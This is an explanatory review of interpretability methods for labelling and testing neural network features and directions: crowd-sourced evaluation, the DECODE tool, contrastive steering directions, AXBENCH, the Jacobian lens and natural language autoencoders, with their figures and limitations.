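Many studies save money by asking people only whether a label fits the most activating inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that this measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper way to test labels across the whole range of activations. They measure the correlation ρ between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept. They studied neurons in image networks, not text features, but the problem of rare concepts is the same.

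Random images are an inefficient way to estimate this correlation, because most do not contain the concept. The researchers instead chose images more often if the neuron was active on them and SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, found the concept in them. They then corrected for this choice:

ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] a(x) c(x)

Here a(x) is the activation and c(x) is the concept's presence, both standardized, p(x) is an image's probability of being chosen under random selection, and q(x) is the probability actually used. An image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen counts one fiftieth as much. This method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

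Raters' mistakes cause another problem. In a trial with clear concepts such as lizards, online workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two people both report seeing it, the probability that it is really there is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 31%

If raters' errors are independent, even two people who agree that an image shows a concept this rare are more likely to be wrong than right. Oikarinen and colleagues improved the estimate by replacing the fixed 1% probability with SigLIP's probability for each image, which cut the number of ratings they needed by a further factor of about five. They could then test a label with 90 images and two raters per image for $0.72, so testing 1,000 labels cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

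All five labelling methods did poorly. The best reached an average correlation of 0.19, and two methods based on language models reached only 0.12. The researchers think the language models' labels were too specific because the models saw only highly activating images. The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), concludes that both labelling methods and the networks may need to become easier to interpret.

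However, SigLIP also helped write the labels for the winning method, which two of the same researchers had developed earlier. Any mistake by SigLIP could therefore affect the labels, the choice of images and the estimates of what the images contained. The winning method kept its lead when the researchers based the estimates on human ratings alone, but SigLIP had still chosen the images.

Shared errors are also a concern for text features, because the same language model often writes and judges a label. In detection, the researchers compare the judge's answers with the feature's real activations, so a false label cannot score well just because it sounds plausible. But the labeller and judge may interpret a vague phrase in the same way when a person would read it differently. They may also miss the same patterns. A model that fails to detect that tokens end in "u" may do no better when given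 a label that correctly describes this pattern.

Using several models can reduce this risk only if their errors differ. In the intruder task, the scores of four strong models correlated at 0.80 to 0.90, which could reflect shared errors as well as real differences between features. Scores can also change when researchers repeat a test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin reran a widely used set of autoencoder tests with new random seeds, among other checks, and found two of the tests too unreliable to use and considerable noise in the others. A high score also does not show that the network learned the feature, since labels for Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as those for fully trained ones.

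### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present software that helps an expert diagnose a small number of features by hand, then extends those judgments to the rest. They tested it on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

For each feature, the expert sees passages from four bands of activation and labels from three language models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. The software also groups similar phrases from the three labels and measures how far the models agree. With N models, a group that contains phrases from m of them contributes

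(m − 1)/(N − 1) × (the total weight of its phrases)

Each model's phrases have a total weight of 1, and the software divides the sum over all groups by the number of models, N. If two of the three models write "missing" and the third writes "legal citations", the first group contributes ½ × 2 = 1 and the second contributes 0, so the agreement is 1/3. The agreement would be 1 if all three had written "missing".

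Experts first compare pairs of features with similar directions to see whether they divide a concept arbitrarily. They then decide whether the labels fit each remaining feature, and finally diagnose what went wrong where the labels don't fit. After each decision, a classifier retrains and predicts the diagnoses of other features. It first suggests typical cases for the expert to examine, then those with the least certain predictions, and finally those for which other classifiers make different predictions.

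Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each spent about two hours on the task. They made 138, 167 and 168 judgments, some of which only moved a feature to the next stage. The table gives the number of features with each final diagnosis, and the number diagnosed by hand in brackets.

| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
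| Well explained: the labels fit | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context: the labels omit a topic or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation: the passages have no clear pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

All three experts attributed most failures to noisy features. If they are right, better labelling would help with only a small share of the failures, and researchers would need to improve the autoencoder itself.

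Comparing the pages for two features exposed problems that neither page could show alone. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label looked accurate by itself, despite this arbitrary gap.

To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final diagnosis by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 each diagnosed the features, and the researcher then consulted the model's reasons before settling on an answer. The reference answers therefore reflect one informed person's judgment, with some influence from a language model. Accuracy is scored by *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. Each F1 score combines precision P and recall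 R as 2PR/(P + R).

| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, all diagnoses | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, diagnoses made by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, diagnoses extended by the classifier | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two experts together | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts together | 0.62 |

Most of the rise to 0.62 came from replacing extended diagnoses with ones made by hand, so it is weaker evidence for using several experts than it appears. At least one expert had diagnosed each feature in the reference set by hand, so pooling all three experts' diagnoses left no extended ones. The pooled result is no better than what each expert achieved on the features they had examined. Only 33 features had judgments from more than one expert, and majority voting on these changed 21 diagnoses, for a net gain of nine correct ones.

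We can therefore learn little from the reference set about the other 16,151 features, for which a classifier made every diagnosis. The classifier did badly on the reference set, but it may be more accurate elsewhere, because the software deliberately chose difficult features for the experts. The classifier also has no access to the passages. In the last two stages, its only input is 11 numbers per feature, which summarize the scores, the activations and the agreement between labels. These numbers may differ little between a feature whose label misses a word ending and one whose label misses a topic. Expert 1's total of 731 features with missed context is based on two examples, and the experts' totals for missed syntax differ by a factor of 17.

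The near-agreement on noisy features is more impressive but has a similar weakness. By default, the software treats features with low average scores as badly explained, and the researchers had set the threshold to split the features roughly in half. If the experts stayed close to this setting, that would partly explain why all three found about half of the features well explained.

The best evidence for human judgment comes from the features the reference set counts as noisy. A rule based only on automatic scores recognized 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. The experts, including their extended diagnoses, recognized between 67% and 87%. They were worse than the rule at finding split concepts and well-explained features, so neither was better overall. But for someone relying on a feature's label, accepting a meaningless feature is a worse error than rejecting a good one.

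Two of the experts read the passages before the language models' labels, but Expert 2 read the labels first and later reversed three decisions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to an initial suggestion. In one case, Expert 2 saw the word "missing" in the labels, found few passages that matched it and rejected the labels, then noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but it is easy to hide the labels until the expert has read the passages.

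Expert 3 asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature responds, because a fixed set of passages could not answer every question about what the feature represents.

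## Directions named without looking at extreme examples

Most of the labels discussed so far came from people or language models that looked at the inputs with extreme scores. Researchers can skip that step by choosing a concept first and building a direction for it, or by having a machine translate an existing direction into words. Both approaches produce a name quickly, but someone still has to check which inputs the name does not cover.

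### Building a direction from contrasting pairs

A researcher builds a direction for a concept by collecting pairs of texts that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible. The table gives invented activations for two pairs of replies. The first number in each activation reflects kindness, the second length and the third topic.

| Reply to | Kind version | Unkind version | Difference |
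|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who is late | (3, 2, 5) | (−1, 1, 5) | (4, 1, 0) |
| A noisy neighbour | (2, 3, −4) | (0, 0, −4) | (2, 3, 0) |

The average difference is (3, 2, 0). Topic cancels out because both replies in a pair share it, but length remains because the kind replies happened to be longer. A long, neutral reply at (0, 6, 0) would therefore score 12, while a short, kind one at (3, 0, 0) would score 9.

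The researcher can write replies of equal length, or estimate a separate direction for length and subtract the part of the average that lies along it, which leaves (3, 0, 0). The same subtraction could in principle have held grooming constant in the mug shots. Subtraction works only for side attributes that someone has thought of.

### A "human values" direction and the public's attempts to move it

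In 2026, an independent researcher built a direction for "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B, an Allen Institute for AI model trained only to predict text. The researcher used 135 pairs of responses, partly drafted by a language model, on 15 topics such as empathy, fairness and privacy. One response in each pair was more considerate than the other. The researcher trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two using the activation at the last token, then removed the components of its direction along length and sentiment.

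The more considerate response scored higher in every pair that the classifier had not seen. This was true at every layer, so the test could not show which layer to use, but steering could. Adding the direction at layer 24 of 64 made the model's text kinder, while adding it at layers 40 and 48 did almost nothing.

Different methods also found different directions from the same pairs. The directions given by the difference of means and the Fisher discriminant had cosine similarities of only 0.40 to 0.44 with the classifier's direction.

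Many of the considerate responses did something constructive while the alternatives did nothing, so the direction might have meant "take action". To check, the researcher wrote six pairs in which both responses were equally active. In one, a person confronts a problem and either treats everyone with respect or humiliates them in public. The kind version scored higher in all six pairs, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries. But six successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. The pairs also support the label "kind versus cruel" better than "human values", which is meant to include privacy and accountability.

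The researcher then turned the direction into a public game. Anyone could submit a short text, which a server placed in front of 16 neutral prompts pᵢ. The score was the average change in cosine with the direction v:

score = (1/16) Σ [cos(h(text + pᵢ), v) − cos(h(pᵢ), v)]

The game also produces extreme examples, but people invent texts with extreme scores instead of ranking existing texts. The highest-scoring entry was an instruction to the model to treat human beings as infinitely valuable, and the lowest was a promise to answer "with cold contempt and impatience", so both fit the label. But strings of brackets and emoticons also scored high, above phrases such as "be kind and honest". The 135 pairs contained nothing like these strings, so no test on held-out pairs could have revealed this.

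The researcher first suspected that the strings moved activations a long way in arbitrary directions, and that some of this movement happened to be along v. If so, dividing each entry's movement along v by its typical movement along a random direction should have lowered the strings in the ranking, but one of them rose from 17th place to 10th.

A second guess was that the strings worked because of quirks in OLMo, while ordinary sentences would also work in other models. The researcher built directions from the same pairs in two Llama models and rescored 80 entries. The strings transferred to the Llama models about as often as the sentences did.

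Of the 30 lowest entries, 80% kept the same sign in both Llama models, compared with 33% of the 30 highest and none of 20 from the middle. The researcher concluded that models may share a representation of contempt more than one of kindness. A simpler possible explanation is that adding almost any text lowers the score in the Llama models, so low entries would keep their sign and high ones would often lose it. The middle group's result supports this, because random signs would agree in both models about a quarter of the time. But a general shift would not explain why the ranking of the lowest entries in OLMo correlated at 0.43 with their ranking in the larger Llama, while for the highest entries the correlation was −0.45.

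The leaderboard scores alone don't show that v is special. No entry moved activations along v more than twice as far as it typically moved them along a random direction. For a direction picked at random, up to about four of the roughly 170 entries could be expected to exceed that ratio by chance.

Steering provides better evidence. Two judges who did not know which direction had produced each text rated the effect of adding v higher than that of any of eight random directions of the same length. A direction no better than random would rank first one time in nine. Subtracting v had little effect, and the researcher withdrew an earlier claim that it made the model hostile. The results therefore support the causal claim only at the high end of the axis.

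### Chosen concepts compared with learned features

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding directions for 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the researchers added 72 that did not. They tested how well each method detected the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. They also steered two Gemma models and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

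| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words, without using activations | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The concepts were labels that a language model had written for sparse autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature with exactly that name. Yet this feature detected the concept rather poorly. When Wu and colleagues ignored the names and chose whichever feature best separated the labelled texts, detection rose to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to the difference of means. Most of the autoencoders' disadvantage came from using the labels to choose a feature. The researchers also attribute the poor result partly to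 labels that describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

The difference of means had an advantage in this test because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, while the Gemma model wrote the ordinary texts that did not. A direction learned from these texts could partly distinguish the two models' writing styles, which would also help on most of the test texts. Word counts probably benefited too, and they scored almost as high as the best directions, so a detection score above 0.9 does not show that a direction captures much beyond vocabulary.

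The best directions for detecting a concept again differed from the best ones for steering towards it. The linear classifier was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoder features. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, far above any direction in the table.

Researchers can build a direction only for a concept they have already thought of. Someone studying judges' decisions could have built directions for age or gender, but probably not for a heavy face, which people named after looking at morphed faces. Researchers can combine the two approaches by using examples to find a concept, then using new pairs to test whether a direction built for it matches the original axis.

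### Correcting a direction with human ratings

Even when the concept is familiar, a few pairs of contrasting words may define it badly. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) studied directions among word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A direction for danger, for example, came from contrasting "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" with "safe", "harmless" and "calm". They used people's ratings of other words to adjust such directions.

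Among thirteen animals held back for testing, the original size direction ranked the mammoth and the whale as the largest and the ant as the third largest. The top two alone would have supported the label "size", but showing the ant as well would have cast doubt on it.

To adjust a direction, the researchers looked for a new direction f that makes the following quantity small:

α Σ (wᵢ·f − c yᵢ − b)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(f, d))

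Here wᵢ is a word's embedding, yᵢ is its average human rating, and d is the original direction. The constants c and b convert ratings to the scale of the scores. The first part rewards agreement with the human ratings, and the second keeps f close to d. The best version also treated the original contrasting words as if people had given them extreme ratings.

Most sets had about 50 words, while each embedding had 300 numbers, so some direction could match any set of ratings. Even when the researchers shuffled the ratings among the words, they got a perfect fit every time. On new words, directions fitted only to ratings ordered 54% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The original directions ordered 64% correctly, and the combined ones 80%. The combined directions beat the original ones by an average of 27 percentage points in the fifth of cases where the original ones did worst,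 and by under 2 points where they did best.

Part of this gain may come from how the researchers counted, because most comparisons were between a new word and a word used for fitting. If the fitted words are in the right order, a new word placed in the middle will be on the correct side of about three quarters of them, whatever the new word means. But the adjusted direction also does better when the 13 animals are compared only with each other, ordering 82% of pairs correctly versus 63% for the original direction.

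### Reading a direction through the words it promotes

The *Jacobian lens* proposes words for a direction whose meaning is unknown. It measures how a small push along the direction changes which words the model is likely to output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for Anthropic's Claude models.

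For one prompt, calculus gives the effect of a tiny change in an activation at layer ℓ on the model's final activation, at the same token or any later one. These effects form a table of numbers called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged the tables over many positions in a thousand prompts to get one table J for each layer. If u_w is the vector that the model uses to compute its output score for word w, then the lens gives a direction v the score

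s_w = u_w · (J v)

and lists the words with the highest scores. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular prompt. Suppose that a push along v changes the score of "advice" by 3, 1 and 2 in three prompts, and that of "ghost" by 5, −4 and −1. The averages are 2 and 0, so "advice" would appear high on the list and "ghost" would not.

An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J and compares v with the output vectors directly. This works fairly well near the end of a network but poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently.

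Gurnee and colleagues approximated the directions for known concepts, each as a sum of 16 word vectors from the lens. The sum captured only 6–7% of a typical direction's variance. In one experiment, the model picked something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the word-based part of one concept's direction for that of another put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the direction was swapped instead. The words can therefore be a good guide to what a model is likely to say, even though they leave most of the direction unexplained.

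The lens also returns only single tokens, so what it can show depends on the model's vocabulary. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, gives an example from Qwen, which has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". The reviewer's team found these tokens in the lens's output when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. The same idea might not show up in a model without such tokens. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and return misleading words for others, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

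### The Assistant Axis in words

Yoo and colleagues applied the lens to the 31 versions of the Assistant Axis they had computed in different languages. The lists below come from three of those versions, with most words translated.

| Language | Assistant end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| English | recommendations, activities, assistance, additional, related | eternal, forever, tiny, astonishing |
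| Tamil | support, either, available, areas, or | fantasy, dreamscape, creator, myth |
| Chinese | erotic, having sex, adherence | really, pretty, everybody, maybe, funny, guys |

For English and Tamil, words such as "eternal" and "myth" suggest the mystical style that strong steering produced, which the label "role-playing" did not. But someone who saw only the words might label the axis "practical versus poetic" and not expect a model to give itself a new name and career.

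Other words would mislead almost anyone. A German word for "erotic" was among the ten strongest at the non-Assistant end in 28 languages, while similar words topped the Assistant end in Chinese. Sexual content seems unlikely to characterize opposite ends of such closely related directions. These words may have unusual vectors that give them extreme scores on many directions, like the outlying sentences that topped many rankings in BERT. Applying the lens to random directions would test this.

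Yoo and colleagues also read the axis a second way, by looking for a few word vectors that add up to something close to it. This gave cleaner results. In Chinese, the first choices included "assessment" and the word beginnings "mitig" (as in "mitigate") and "interven" (as in "intervene"). Someone still has to decide which of the two lists to trust and what its words have in common.

The logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language. Comparing the axis with sparse autoencoder features gave mixed results. Near the non-Assistant end, one common feature was labeled as relating to vivid, poetic language, and another, present in all 31 languages, to years and dates.

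### Translating activations into sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* produces whole descriptions instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The *verbalizer* V takes an activation h and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* R reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

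L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructor then learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

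In one test, a Claude model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A text description of the model's activations at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then reconstructed activations from both versions. They used the difference between this contrasting pair as a direction, and steering along it changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

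Many statements in the descriptions are false. For Claude Opus 4.6, a language model judged 64% of the claims about a text's theme to be correct, but only 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects this way, and those are often the claims that interest them most.

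An autoencoder's descriptions can be false even when its reconstructions are accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on a small Qwen model in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. The finished autoencoder captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% when the summaries were ordinary, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction.

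One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose initial summaries covered only the end of the text captured 67% of the variance, so a description can apparently get most of its score by being right about the last few words, even if it is wrong about the rest. Larger models may do better, judging by the figures for Claude.

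### Labels from descriptions and labels from examples

A verbalizer learns to describe complete activations, but a learned axis is only a direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the directions of sparse autoencoder features. Some of the descriptions matched the features' top examples, but they called the attempt "super unscientific" and could not explain why it sometimes worked.

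In 2026, another researcher tried a less direct method on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, the researcher took the five texts that activated it most and had a verbalizer describe the model's activation at the strongest token in each. Claude then wrote a label from these descriptions without seeing the texts, although the texts still determined which activations the verbalizer described. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the same five texts.

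Another Claude model then tested the labels by detection and fuzzing, and labels from both labeling methods scored close to chance. About 40% of the labels were closer to the wrong texts on an embedding score.

For one feature, Claude used the texts to write a label about the website Redbubble and function words in instructions for using it. Its label based on the descriptions was broader, covering product listings and selling guides. The broader label also fits the fourth text, which seems to come from a shop that sells honey. Neither label fits the seventh text, a note about a software fix, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

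The researcher suggests that labels based on the top five texts failed because the test used the next ten, which activate the features less. That may explain some of the failures but not all of them, because in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, labels based on top passages still did much better than chance on passages that activated the features less. The features may have been unusually unclear, or something may have gone wrong with the test. Either way, the result cannot show that the two methods are equally good, because a difference between them would not show up on a test where everything scores near chance.

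The researcher then proposed sorting features before labelling them. *Input features* depend on the token where the feature is most active and the words just before it, such as a feature for "Dallas". *Output features* are easier to understand from the words that follow, such as one that makes a model name a capital city. *Cross features* need both, and *obscure features* have no visible pattern in either.

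To sort them automatically, a program would take the same few words from each of a feature's n top examples, turn each excerpt into a vector eᵢ, and average the similarity over all pairs:

S = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{i<j} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

If the words before or after the token with the strongest activation were similar enough across examples, a cheap model would write the label. A stronger model would label the cross features, and people would examine the obscure features, perhaps with help from a verbalizer.

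The researcher has not yet tested this plan, which would leave people more time for the features that need it most. But similar excerpts are weak evidence of a meaningful feature, since the top sentences for random directions in BERT also resembled each other. The words that follow a token in existing text don't show what a feature does to the output. Some features would also fit two groups, such as one that is active in texts about bidding and promotes the word "war".
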